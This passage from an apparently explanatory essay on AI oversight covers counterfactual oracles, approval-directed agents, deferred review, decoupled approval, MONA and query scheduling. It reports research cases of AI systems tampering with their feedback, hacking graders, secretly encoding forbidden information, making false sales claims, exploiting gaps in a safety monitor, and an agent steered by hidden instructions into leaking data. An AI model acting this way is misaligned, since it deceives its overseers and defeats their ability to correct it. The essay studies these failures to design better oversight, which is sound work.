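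Even when users follow the rule, the erased world can be strange. In *Contest* (2019), which offered $1,000 for good questions to put to oracles, Armstrong warns that a counterfactual oracle's answer may mean nothing real to its users because it is "about another world, that we don't inhabit". His remedy is to decide in advance what will happen in that world. For example, to find a promising research team among a million projects, the users commit to funding two random teams for a year if an erasure occurs and comparing their results. They then ask which team would most consistently do better in that comparison. Similarly, Armstrong and O'Rourke say that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure.

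According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* (2020), the best entries used the oracle to automate or speed up difficult human work. When the oracle's answer is erased, people have to do the work themselves. Otherwise, they read a prediction of what they would have produced. One commenter on the contest worried about what else might happen in worlds where the answer is erased, since the oracle's predictions are about those worlds, and suggested "erasure insurance" to compensate clients who lose an answer.

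Rubi and Johannes consider replacing the missing answer with one from a simpler oracle that gives fixed probabilities. Users would still have something to act on, so the predicted world would stay closer to the real one. The natural equivalent in counterfactual oversight is to let the car keep acting on its own prediction during a query.

### Dai's comparison with ordinary supervised learning

One contest entry proposed asking an oracle to predict the best future posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, and its author noticed that this resembled the human in the counterfactual loop. Soon afterwards, Wei Dai argued that the two ideas are the same. In Dai's account, an erasure "just means that the current episode has been selected as a training episode", and Christiano's oversight is a counterfactual oracle that predicts a human's judgements.

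In Dai's version, the oracle learns from the distance between its output and a correct answer, called the label. To keep the output from influencing the label, the designers lock the output away until they compute the distance. People preparing the label may see the question but not the output.

The comparison makes the oracle much less exotic, and it seems to describe the learning method correctly. It also shows that a condition is missing. Dai requires that the *output* not affect the label, but doesn't address whether the *selection* affects it. This omission is harmless in ordinary supervised learning, where choosing a photograph for labelling doesn't change what is in it. But choosing the car's decision for labelling stops the car. The car can therefore meet Dai's requirement, because the overseer never sees its prediction, and still learn to pull over.

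In a reply to Dai's post, the alignment researcher Alex Turner also doubts that anyone can assume the label is independent of the output. A physical machine computes the loss, and a capable oracle might interfere with the machine, so making the grading hard to hack runs into the same problems as keeping an AI in a box. Dai answers that locking the output away should at least greatly reduce the risk.

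Christiano replies that gradient descent, the usual training method, won't optimise for hacking the grader. He would study the danger as a problem of inner alignment, meaning whether the trained model pursues the objective its designers trained it on. At first Dai thinks this is enough. On this view, the remaining task is to tell a safe model, which minimises the true distance from the label, from an unsafe one, which minimises the grader's reading. This is hard because the two behave identically until the unsafe one has an opportunity to hack the grader.

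Dai then sees that a model that cares about the true distance could still reduce it by changing the label. The designers need a model that minimises the distance while treating the label as beyond its influence, even if it could break out and change the label. Dai calls this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and has edited the post to record the change of mind.

Another commenter, Ofer, asks whether training could produce a model that optimises for success in future episodes as well as the current one. He imagines an algorithm that scrambles a model's parameters whenever the model fails. Only models that keep succeeding stay intact, so the algorithm favours those whose actions help them succeed later. Christiano doesn't count this as an episodic algorithm, and says that most algorithms in use are known to optimise roughly for each episode separately. Ofer accepts that his argument doesn't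 apply to gradient descent. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, still finds the failure plausible, because models that optimise across episodes may be easier for training to find.

All of these concerns are about a model that influences its own training. The motorway fault would appear even in a perfectly honest predictor that optimized only for the current decision. Nobody in the thread raises this fault.

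### Answering as if the car had never stopped

One fix is to tell the overseer to ignore the pause and answer the question "what should the car have done at that moment, if it had kept moving?" If the overseer follows this instruction exactly, the score no longer depends on the query, so the two averages are equal.

The overseer's answer therefore depends heavily on the snapshot, the record they see. It has to show the road at the moment of decision, including the car's speed, the gaps in the traffic and whatever the system knew. A live camera feed would show a stationary car, and a recording that continued for even a few seconds after that moment would show the cars behind braking. The snapshot also has to contain enough for the overseer to work out what the traffic would have done if the car had not stopped.

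The overseer has to imagine that drive and rate it while the real car is stopped in a live lane. With a query probability of 0.001%, 99,999 decisions in 100,000 go ahead without a stop, so an overseer can practise by forecasting the traffic in recordings of ordinary driving and checking the forecasts against what followed. But they can't check their forecast of the drive that the query interrupted. Rubi and Johannes raise a similar problem for oracles. Nobody can verify what would have happened in a counterfactual world, so training may favour a version of it that is easier to predict but less accurate.

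Occasional lapses may not matter. Suppose the overseer forgets the instruction in a fraction q of queries and scores the actions for a stopped car instead. With the scores in the table, the system learns an average score of 0.95 − 0.75q for carrying on and 0.3 + 0.6q for pulling over, so it keeps driving correctly unless q exceeds about 48%. Fewer lapses can reverse a closer decision. If the right action is better by only 0.05 for a moving car, and the wrong one is better by 0.7 for a stopped car, lapses in 7% of queries would reverse the choice.

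A designer might prefer that the system make the correction. Armstrong's post on sequence predictors gives a formula for making an AI disregard one route of influence, by scoring actions as if some variable took its default values. For the car, the variable would be whether it has stopped, and the default would be that it hasn't. The system would then need scores from decisions that led to a query but not to a stop. Armstrong assumes that the combinations his formula uses can occur, but a query without a stop never occurs under blocking queries.

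A more basic difficulty with the instruction to ignore the pause is that the stationary car needs an answer too. "Carry on at 100 km/h" is the right lesson for future decisions but poor advice for a car stopped in the middle lane. The overseer would have to give one answer for training and another to get the car moving safely, and the system would have to keep them apart. Waiting could still prevent the action under review, but at this query probability that protects only one decision in 100,000. The car gains nothing else by waiting for an answer about a drive in which it never stopped.

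## Reviewing decisions later so that the system need not wait

If the overseer reviews decisions later, the car on the motorway doesn't have to stop. In the Arbital post on the counterfactual loop, Christiano mentions in a parenthesis that the overseer can give feedback "long after the decision", but he doesn't develop the idea. To allow this, the system only has to store a snapshot when the coin lands heads, so that the overseer can answer hours or days later.

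Reviewing decisions later cuts the average delay per decision from pL with blocking queries to zero, and queries can't interrupt the car while it is overtaking. The difference between queried and unqueried situations also disappears, because a query no longer affects what happens on the road. The overseer still spends as many hours answering queries.

A long L slows down learning instead of work. Suppose a fleet of a thousand cars makes ten decisions a second each, and the overseer answers after 24 hours. The fleet makes 864 million decisions while it waits, so a mistake that happens once in a million decisions happens another 864 times. That adds little to the 100,000 times it happens on average before one instance is selected for review at p = 0.001%. The delay matters much more for a mistake that happens once in a thousand decisions, which is repeated another 864,000 times before the answer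 arrives.

The extra time lets the overseer think longer, and Christiano suggests a way to test whether this helps. Researchers would record the context of a decision, let people deliberate over it at length, and see whether an AI system or a human on the spot had predicted their conclusion more accurately. He has in mind decisions that people make quickly or under emotional pressure, including the use of weapons. If the AI system predicts better, he thinks the objection to automating such decisions becomes much weaker.

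The Arbital post on approval-directed agents has a looser version, called "learning from examples". The overseer, Hugh, may rate any action at any past step, including actions that the agent, Arthur, didn't take, so Hugh never has to be available at a particular moment. Arthur learns from these ratings to predict others.

But Hugh also chooses what to rate, and the scheme doesn't require him to choose at random. If he rates only the near misses that warehouse staff report to him, Arthur gets no correction for mistakes that nobody noticed. Choosing the steps at random would restore the sampling guarantee. Christiano calls the idea promising but says he wouldn't want to use it in a high-stakes situation.

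### What a snapshot has to contain

An overseer who answers the next day has only the snapshot and can't ask for another camera angle, as they could have while the forklift was waiting. If the snapshot shows the wet floor but not that the boxes hold glass, the overseer may give a bad answer without realising that anything is missing.

A recent experiment on live approvals gives some idea of how much the record matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an AI agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and only the earlier steps show what is wrong.

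The experimenters gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and showed each volunteer one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
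| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of rearranging it is uncertain, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers with either of the two fullest displays approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests. The reviewers decided in under a minute, and an overseer with an hour would presumably do better. But a snapshot of only the final moment would have left out the file's history and the user's instructions, which the reviewers needed most.

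A system that summarises its own behaviour may leave out incriminating details. Hossain and colleagues use a separate recorder that logs what the agent did, without relying on the agent's own account. Their monitor returns "unknown" when the evidence is incomplete, so that a gap in the record doesn't count as safe.

Deferred review could also let the overseer answer "unknown", but if the system simply drops those cases, the remaining ones are no longer a random sample of its work. For instance, if the car's cameras record badly in fog, the car would learn very little about driving in fog.

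### Rating a decision after seeing how it turned out

An overseer who reviews a decision later may already know how the decision turned out. Christiano says Hugh could use "the benefit of hindsight" in his hypothetical ratings. But he also advises Hugh to rate a bridge crossing on what Arthur knew at the time, and that advice is harder to follow when the review comes late.

In the earlier example, Hugh rates a safe crossing 1, staying off 0.995 and a collapse 0, and each crossing has a 1% chance of collapse. If he rates each crossing by its result, the ratings average 0.99 in the long run, and Arthur correctly learns to stay off. But there is a 60% chance that 50 reviewed crossings include no collapse, in which case Arthur would see an average of 1 and learn to drive across. If Hugh knew the odds and ignored the result, he would rate even the first crossing 0.99. Rating decisions by their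 results can therefore miss the rare disasters that an overseer most wants to prevent.

Rewarding a system for results can also reward plans that the overseer doesn't understand. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a training method in which each action earns an immediate reward plus the overseer's forecast of how useful it will be later. In one test, a language model rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the applicant based on the rewritten text. Nationality always predicts the correct decision in the artificial data, so a model can score better by secretly encoding it in the rewritten text.

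When trained on a rater's forecasts, the model didn't cheat. Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the forecast with an actual result by passing the rewritten application to a frozen decision-maker and scoring its decision. The model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more warmly or more coldly. Training could reward this without anyone approving of it, because the score came from the result.

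Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* for collecting feedback in hindsight, after evaluators have seen the consequences of an interaction. They trained shopping chatbots on ratings given straight after the conversation, and the chatbots learned to make false claims, such as that a television had 8K resolution. Satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases fell. When evaluators saw a simulated result of the purchase before rating, both satisfaction and real value rose. The evaluators in training were language models, but a study with human participants also favoured hindsight.

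The two findings are compatible. Liang and colleagues deal with a single persuasive answer, and their simulator can work without seeing the conversation, so the chatbot can't influence the simulated result by what it says. Farquhar and colleagues worry about multi-step plans, where an early step sets up a later result. They consider forecasts the safer choice for future systems with superhuman abilities.

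A reasonable compromise for deferred review would be to end the snapshot at the moment of decision, collect the rating, and only then show the overseer what happened. The overseer could still learn from experience, but the result wouldn't determine the rating of the decision that produced it. This won't always work, because an overseer who has read about a crash in the newspaper, for example, will recognise the snapshot.

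### When the answer comes too late

A deferred answer comes too late to change the decision it concerns. If the forklift has already crushed someone, the overseer's "go round" can only help prevent later accidents. Deferral still gives up very little protection, because at p = 0.001% making the system wait for answers would have stopped only one such decision in 100,000.

Christiano proposes a separate rule for irreversible mistakes. In high-stakes settings, he says, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult the real Hugh before acting, even if Arthur correctly knows what Hugh wants. That way, Arthur will also ask when he wrongly believes he knows. Hugh can do this by rating "consult Hugh" higher than any other action. Arthur then predicts that rating and asks.

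This brings back the wait, but only in situations that Hugh has singled out, rather than at random. It suits a large payment or the deletion of a database, where an hour's delay usually does little harm, but it doesn't help a car that has to swerve. It also relies on Arthur to recognise when the stakes are high, which he has to learn from the same imperfect ratings as everything else.

Acting before the answer arrives creates another problem, because the action can influence the answer. For example, an assistant that flatters its overseer may get more favorable reviews later. Christiano has acknowledged an extreme case, in which an agent expects to seize control of the rating system later and enter its own ratings for today's actions. If it chooses today's actions based on those expected ratings, the expectation can become self-fulfilling. A blocking query reduces this problem because the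 overseer answers before the action under review has had any effect.

### Giving the human a different question

One way to separate the answer from the action is to have the human work on a different question. *Implementing our considered judgment* contains two algorithms that do this using a powerful predictor and a log of questions and answers. The function J answers a question by predicting which answer would come next in the log. Christiano wants J to give the answer he would give after working on the question for a few days, with J available to answer smaller questions along the way.

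In the simpler algorithm, J usually just answers the user's question. With 1% probability, the program also runs a training session:

1. J answers the user's question.
2. The program generates a random question.
3. Christiano spends a few days answering the random question, with help from J.
4. The program adds the random question and his answer to the log.

The user need not wait for steps 2 to 4, which concern a different question. But Christiano shows that this algorithm fails. A question here is any computer file of up to a gigabyte, so nearly every random question is meaningless. A predictor could be right about 99.999% of random questions by learning how the human responds to gibberish, and still be wrong about every real question, because the log would contain almost nothing to correct it.

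Even a rare success would be misleading. Christiano gives the example of a person who flips 100,000 coins and finds that they spell out a sensible question about scientific method. The person would conclude that something fishy was going on and might answer differently as a result. The stopped car example had a similar fault, since the overseer also answered in circumstances that the system's ordinary decisions don't share.

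The improved algorithm trains the predictor to produce realistic questions as well as answers. Each log entry starts with a marker. A 0 means that a question and its answer follow, and a 1 means that only a question follows. A training session now goes like this:

1. J answers the user's question.
2. The predictor continues the log after a 1, which produces a practice question of the kind it expects to find there.
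3. Christiano answers the practice question, with help from J.
4. The program picks at random one of the questions that J answered during steps 1 and 3.
5. With probability 1/2, the program logs a 0, the practice question and Christiano's answer. Otherwise, it logs a 1 and the question it picked in step 4.

The predictor learns from the entries marked 1 what J really has to answer, and uses them to make up similar practice questions. If its predictions are good, the practice questions have the same distribution as the picked ones, so Christiano puts his effort into questions that resemble real work.

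The match isn't perfect for the user's own questions, though Christiano doesn't mention this. Suppose he asks J 99 smaller questions in each session. If step 4 gives all 100 questions an equal chance, users' questions make up only 1% of the sample. But there is one session for every 100 user questions, so J answers 100 questions from users for every 99 from Christiano, which makes users' questions about half of J's work. Picking them more often in step 4 would correct this.

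The method also requires the predictor to generate realistic cases. That may be manageable for written questions, but a question about a forklift involves a whole situation, so the predictor would have to generate a convincing warehouse. Deferred review avoids this problem by using snapshots of situations that occurred.

### Rating an action the system did not take

Decoupled approval keeps the real situation and changes only the action that the overseer rates. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues developed it at DeepMind to stop agents from tampering with their own feedback (*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, 2020). They start from a blocking design, in which the agent describes each action to the overseer and waits for a score before acting, so the action can't corrupt its own score. They call this design impractical and aim for a similar effect while letting the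 overseer answer at another time.

In each situation s, the agent's policy π gives every available action a probability. The agent draws an action a and carries it out. It also draws a second action k, independently and from the same probabilities, and asks the supervisor to rate k. It then adjusts the policy's parameters θ by the rule

θ_new = θ + α × d × ∇ log π(k | s),

where α is the step size and d is the score that the agent observes. The last factor is the direction in which θ has to move to make k more likely, so high scores make k more likely in future. Ordinary approval training uses the same rule with k = a.

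Tampering changes the observed score. Uesato and colleagues assume that d = δ(s, k) + c, where δ(s, k) is the supervisor's true rating and c is a distortion that depends on what the agent did but not on what it asked about. Since a and k are independent, the average update, leaving out α, is

E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)].

The final factor is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so raising some lowers others by the same total. The distortion therefore doesn't affect the average, however large it is.

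Their smallest example has a good action with a true rating of 1 and a bad action with a true rating of 0. Taking the bad action adds 10 to any score the agent receives. In ordinary approval training, the good action scores 1 and the bad one scores 10, so the agent learns to take the bad one. If the agent instead chooses the action it takes separately from the action it asks about, and takes each action half the time, the distortion averages 5 whichever action it asks about. The good action then averages 6 and the bad one 5. Christiano has made the same point with an action that makes Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2. If Hugh still rates another action 0.1 higher, an approval-directed agent prefers that other action.

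Independence can easily be lost, as happened when Uesato and colleagues also tested a version based on Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's score. While the policy favours the bad action, the agent both takes it and asks about it more often, so the action becomes associated with high scores. Giving more weight to scores for actions that the agent rarely asks about corrects this. In the small example, the corrected version preferred the good action at least 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 15 runs without the correction and none with ordinary approval training.

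The main experiments used a simulated 3D world in which agents collected apples. The distance between two movable blocks stored the feedback, so an agent could change its score by pushing a block. In the Unlock Door task, small apples were worth 1 and a large apple behind a door was worth 10:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
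| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with feedback stored out of reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Policy gradient is the method that uses the update rule above. Most of the improvement over standard training came from approval itself, which rewards each action on its own and so gives the agent no reason to set up later tampering. Decoupling cut the remaining tampering by half or more. On 1,000 small random problems, decoupled approval training reached at least 80% of the approver's own performance every time, while ordinary approval training did so 35% of the time. In a second apple-collecting task, where the approver already discouraged tampering, all the approval methods tampered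 in only 1% to 3% of episodes, and decoupling did not reduce this further.

The approver in these experiments was a neural network trained on the true rewards, and it answered immediately; no human took part. A supervisor could plausibly answer later, but Uesato and colleagues didn't test this. With a long delay, the policy will have changed since it drew k, and the update would need a further correction for that.

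The assumption about c is also strong, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score only when the supervisor is asked about that same action. It also fails for the motorway stop, where the pause added 0.6 to the score for pulling over and subtracted 0.75 from the score for carrying on. Decoupling wouldn't cancel such a distortion, and it helps the car only by letting it keep driving while the supervisor thinks.

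Rating an action that never happened has an advantage in late reviews, because no result can influence the rating. But the supervisor has to imagine what would have followed, which Uesato and colleagues expect to make feedback harder to give. The advantage also shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. If the policy gives its most likely action a probability of 95%, the agent will ask about the same action it takes at least 90% of the time. An approval-directed agent that always picks the top-rated action would ask only about that action, unless its designers made it choose some questions at random.

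Farquhar and colleagues describe decoupled approval as similar to MONA but based on stronger assumptions. MONA has the overseer rate the action taken instead of drawing a second one, and the rating doesn't use the action's actual consequences. MONA suits deferred review well because training can happen offline, so the approval may come from a slow process such as a prediction market or an entire research project. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA among the methods for preventing deception by AI agents.

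MONA's original tests didn't establish how well it works when a trained model must predict the approval, as counterfactual oversight requires. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested this in a small grid world where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects the box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. In the original project's data, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of cases, while MONA with perfect approval led to no cheating and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9%. With predicted approval, Heath's best run also had no cheating but showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time.

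Heath blames the agent's incompetence on too little training. The run had 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it was too short to show whether more training would make the agent competent or bring the cheating back.

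## Choosing when to ask

Deferred review lets a car keep driving, but nobody reviews an action until the car has carried it out. The overseer can stop bad actions only if the system uses blocking queries, but the designer can at least choose when they happen. A forklift, for example, could ask only while it is parked in its bay, only when its predictions are uncertain, or mostly during its first week.

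The forum post *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* states the interruption problem more plainly than any of Christiano's posts described above. It considers a system that asks a human whenever its predictors disagree, and points out that they may disagree at "an inopportune time" for a pause. It credits Christiano with discussing this as a general failure of counterfactual oversight.

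### Waiting for a safe place to stop

A safe stopping point is a moment when the system can wait without harm or much loss. The document editor reaches one after every edit, the trading system whenever it has no half-finished pair of trades, and the car only when it has parked.

If the system flips its coin only at safe stopping points, pauses do little harm, but the overseer never sees a decision that the car made while overtaking. The system could instead flip the coin at every decision and, on heads, drive on to the next safe stopping point before asking. This keeps the sample representative, but by the time the car stops to ask about an overtaking manoeuvre, it has already finished it. The answer can't change that manoeuvre, so the car may as well drive on without waiting, as in deferred review.

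Blocking protects a decision only if the system asks its question before the decision is made. The forum post suggests that the system predict which questions will come up, pick one that its predictors disagree about, and ask the human ahead of time. For example, while a forklift is in its bay, the system could ask about the wet patch on its next route. The author wants the search for such questions to be weak, because one of the predictors may be malicious and a powerful search could expose the human to a question that this predictor had shaped. The author calls asking ahead a partial solution. It can't help with surprises, such as a worker who steps out from behind a shelf.

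### What uneven sampling costs

The sampling guarantee needs the same query probability in every situation. If p varies with the situation s, Bayes' rule gives

P(s | heads) = p(s) × P(s) / p̄,

where p̄ is the average query probability. The overseer then sees too many of the situations with a high p and too few of the others. Christiano's posts don't work through this case, but an example shows how much it matters. Suppose the forklift makes 100,000 decisions, and its designer sets a low query probability for the hazardous ones:

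| Kind of decision | Number | Query probability | Expected answers | Weight per answer (1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 90,000 | 2% | 1,800 | 50 |
| Hazardous | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 |

Hazardous decisions make up 10% of the work but less than 0.6% of the answers. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of imbalance by weighting each answer by 1/p, where p is the probability of asking about that decision. Each wrong decision then has probability p of adding 1/p to the estimated number of mistakes, and otherwise adds nothing, so it adds 1 on average. The correction works only for decisions where p is above zero. If the forklift never asks while its boxes are raised, there are no answers about raised boxes to weight.

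Even where p is above zero, the correction is accurate only on average. Suppose 1% of the hazardous decisions are wrong, which makes 100 mistakes. The chance that review catches at least one of them is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. So about nine times in ten, the weighted estimate of the forklift's hazardous mistakes is zero. When review catches one, the estimate is 1,000, ten times the true number. The weights also make the whole sample less informative. By a standard formula, (Σw)²/Σw², the 1,810 weighted answers carry about as much information as 690 equally weighted ones.

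Spreading the same 1,810 queries evenly would produce 181 hazardous answers and an 84% chance of catching at least one mistake, but it would also stop the forklift in hazardous situations 181 times instead of 10. At an error rate of 1%, finding one mistake takes 100 hazardous answers on average, whatever the value of p. With blocking queries, each of those answers requires stopping the forklift in a hazardous situation. A designer could avoid these stops by using blocking queries at safe stopping points and deferred review everywhere else, with the same p for both.

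Uneven probabilities also give the system a chance to learn where nobody is likely to check.

### Asking when the predictions disagree

The overseer spends most of their time confirming predictions that were already right. In *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, on Arbital, Christiano asks how much a system could gain by choosing which questions to ask a human. His hypothetical system answers 100,000 questions a day, and a human has time to answer one. A single unacceptably bad prediction makes the whole day go badly.

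He assumes that over any series of human answers, the predictor's total error is at most 10 bits more than that of a good enough predictor. On a bad day, the predictor is at least 1 bit worse across the day's 100,000 questions, so answering one at random uses up at least 1/100,000 of a bit on average. At that rate, there could be 1,000,000 bad days, or more than 2,700 years of them, before the 10 bits run out. If the human always answers the most disputed question instead, there are at most 1,000 bad days.

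That better figure requires a predictor that keeps an explicit list of hypotheses, with at least one in 1,000 of them good enough. Neural networks have no such list, and Christiano leaves the problem open for them. Taylor et al. (2016) list a related problem first among eight research topics, which is how to train a system to notice and report cases that its training data don't settle. They cite as a precedent the KWIK ("knows what it knows") framework, in which a learner must either answer accurately or admit that it doesn't know.

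Searching for disputed questions has its own danger. A malicious predictor could disagree with the others on some "weird" question that does harm when a human sees it. The forum post on mixed predictors, written to address this danger, proposes that the system take questions only as they arise. If the predictors with good records agree, the system uses their answer. If they disagree, it asks the human, uses the human's answer and scores each predictor against it. A malicious predictor then has to wait for a suitable question to come up naturally.

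This design led the author to worry about inopportune pauses, and there is reason to expect many. A forklift's predictors will probably agree about empty aisles and disagree about smoke or a child in the warehouse. Pausing is often dangerous in unfamiliar situations, so asking when unsure could cause worse interruptions than asking at random. The predictors can also agree and be wrong. If they were all trained on half-empty aisles, they may make the same mistake about crowded ones, and a system that asks only when they disagree will never ask about it.

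High stakes are another obvious reason to ask, but they have to be set against the cost of waiting. Let e be the chance that the prediction is wrong and H the harm of acting on a wrong one. Waiting for an answer is worthwhile if

e × H > C(s, L),

assuming that the overseer's answer is right. For a $100,000 payment with a 1% chance of going to a fraudster, e × H is $1,000, far more than an hour's delay usually costs. For a car that must swerve, H is enormous, but so is the cost of waiting. The rule also depends on the system's own estimate of e, so a confident mistake gets through. A small random chance of a query in every situation would eventually reveal such mistakes, and it would keep p above zero so that weighting by 1/p could work.

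### Paying for answers

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, have built the decision to ask into the learning problem. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that earns a reward at every step but sees it only if it pays a fee c. In their simplest case, the agent chooses repeatedly among a few actions whose average rewards it doesn't know. It tries to minimise the expected value of

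Σ (μ* − R_t + c × Q_t),

where μ* is the average reward of the best action, R_t is the reward at step t, and Q_t is 1 if the agent pays to see it and 0 otherwise.

The best strategy is to ask at every step for some number of steps and then never again. An agent that declines to ask knows no more at the next step and has less time left to use an answer, so asking still isn't worth the fee. This reasoning assumes that the average rewards stay the same. If the warehouse changed, an agent that had stopped asking would never find out that the right answers had changed.

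Krueger and colleagues point out that in larger problems, some rewards aren't worth observing at all. Every chess game includes the opening position, so knowing its reward can't change any move. In one of their test environments, a path that forks near the end, the agent should ask only about the rewards of the last two states.

Krueger and colleagues assume that rewards arrive without delay, so nothing happens to the environment while the human responds. They acknowledge that this is impossible when the agent acts much faster than the human. They also suggest varying the fee with the situation, perhaps with a human setting it as the agent works. If the fee were the waiting cost C(s, L), the agent would favour safe stopping points without needing a list of them. It would also stop asking wherever the fee exceeded the value of an answer, so p would be zero there. *Active Reinforcement Learning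 with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) builds on the 2016 workshop version of this work and applies a search through possible futures to the same problem.

### Limiting how often the human has to act

A different approach is to prove that queries become rare. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a learner that copies a human demonstrator. At each step, it does the following:

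1. It ranks its models of the demonstrator by how probable they are, given the demonstrator's choices so far.
2. It keeps each model whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these models gives, and takes the action with that probability.
4. With whatever probability is left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

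Suppose one model gives "go round" a probability of 0.9 and "go across" 0.1, while another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The learner goes round with probability 0.6, goes across with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.3.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the query probabilities θ_t satisfy

E[Σ θ_t³] ≤ |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the probability that the learner initially gives to the true model of the demonstrator. The query probability must therefore shrink towards zero, but the queries may never end. If θ_t were 1/√t, for example, the cubes would add up to only about 2.6, yet the learner would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and keep asking after that.

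They tested the learner on an imaginary travel agency that recommends restaurants to three clients, who leave if the recommendations seem wrong. The learner started with about half a million models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of 487 times per run, or on 1.5% of all steps and about 4% of those on which a client wanted a recommendation. No client left. If every model starts out equally likely, the theorem's limit for this example is about 2 × 10^50, so it guarantees that queries become rare but is too loose to predict when.

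When the learner asks, the demonstrator chooses the action for that step and the environment responds. Cohen and colleagues also prove that events which would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely with the learner in charge. This proof, unlike their limit on queries, assumes a "fair" environment, in which an action has the same effect whoever chose it. Blocking queries in traffic violate the assumption, because "carry on" has a different effect when a human chooses it after an hour's stop than when the car chooses it at once.

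*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) deals with traps, which are states that permanently reduce what a system can achieve. A system that learns by trial and error discovers a trap by falling into it. Kosoy's system can instead delegate any action to a human advisor. It keeps a set of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's habits, and drops those that become too improbable. It takes an action itself only if, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor would sometimes take that action. Otherwise it delegates and learns from what the advisor does.

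Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. Under these assumptions, a system that plans over roughly T rounds delegates a number of times proportional to T^(1/4), and loses total reward proportional to T^(3/4) compared with perfect play. Planning 10,000 times further ahead therefore takes only about ten times as many delegations.

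The advisor's action has the same effect on the environment as the system's own action would, and also takes one round. The advisor therefore has to decide as quickly as the system does, which rules out the long deliberation that Christiano wants. In a real car, leaving the controls alone for an hour while the advisor thinks could itself be a trap. Kosoy's results and those of Cohen and colleagues apply to blocking queries only if the environment doesn't change during the wait.

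### Asking mostly at the start

Asking most of the queries early lets the designer choose where the system stops. For example, a new forklift can spend its first week in an empty yard, where pausing does no harm.

Early answers can also be unusually informative, and Cohen and colleagues suggest starting with a run of consecutive queries. If half the learner's models confidently predict one action and half another, a single answer nearly doubles the probability of the true model, so ten such answers raise it about a thousandfold. Asking questions in batches may suit the human too. Cohen and colleagues mention a learner by Hoque and colleagues that, once it starts asking, continues until its estimated error falls below a lower threshold than the one for starting. It asks more questions in total but interrupts the human less often.

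Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, ran an early test of asking at the start, using three Atari video games. In each game they chose an outcome to count as a catastrophe. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the player must not shoot its own barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. The experiment had three stages:

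1. For about 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent tried a catastrophic action, the researcher blocked it, substituted a safe one and gave the agent a penalty.
2. The game stopped while the researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions.
3. The Blocker took over from the human, and the agent played at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

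Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the agents still died, but the rate fell 50-fold, from one death every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

The Road Runner agent could gain from gaps in the Blocker's training, because dying at the right moment let it replay part of the first level and score more than it would on the second. An early version of the Blocker worked well until the agent had played about 16 million frames. The agent then learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer to kill it, and the Blocker didn't detect the danger. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

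This can happen when p drops to zero after the start. No human was watching by the time the agent found its new trick. Random queries would have helped only if they were fairly frequent. At 0.002 deaths per frame and Christiano's p of 0.001%, an overseer would see one fatal frame for every 50 million frames played, compared with one for every 500,000 at p = 0.1%.

Human oversight was cheap in Pong because a beginner makes so many mistakes. Saunders and colleagues calculate the human time needed as

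time per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training.

For Pong this was 0.8 seconds per frame × 166 frames per example × 120 examples, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the danger, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames, so collecting the same 120 examples would take about 110 days. A competent system that rarely makes mistakes is therefore a poor source of early training examples, unless someone makes it seek out dangerous situations in a safe environment.

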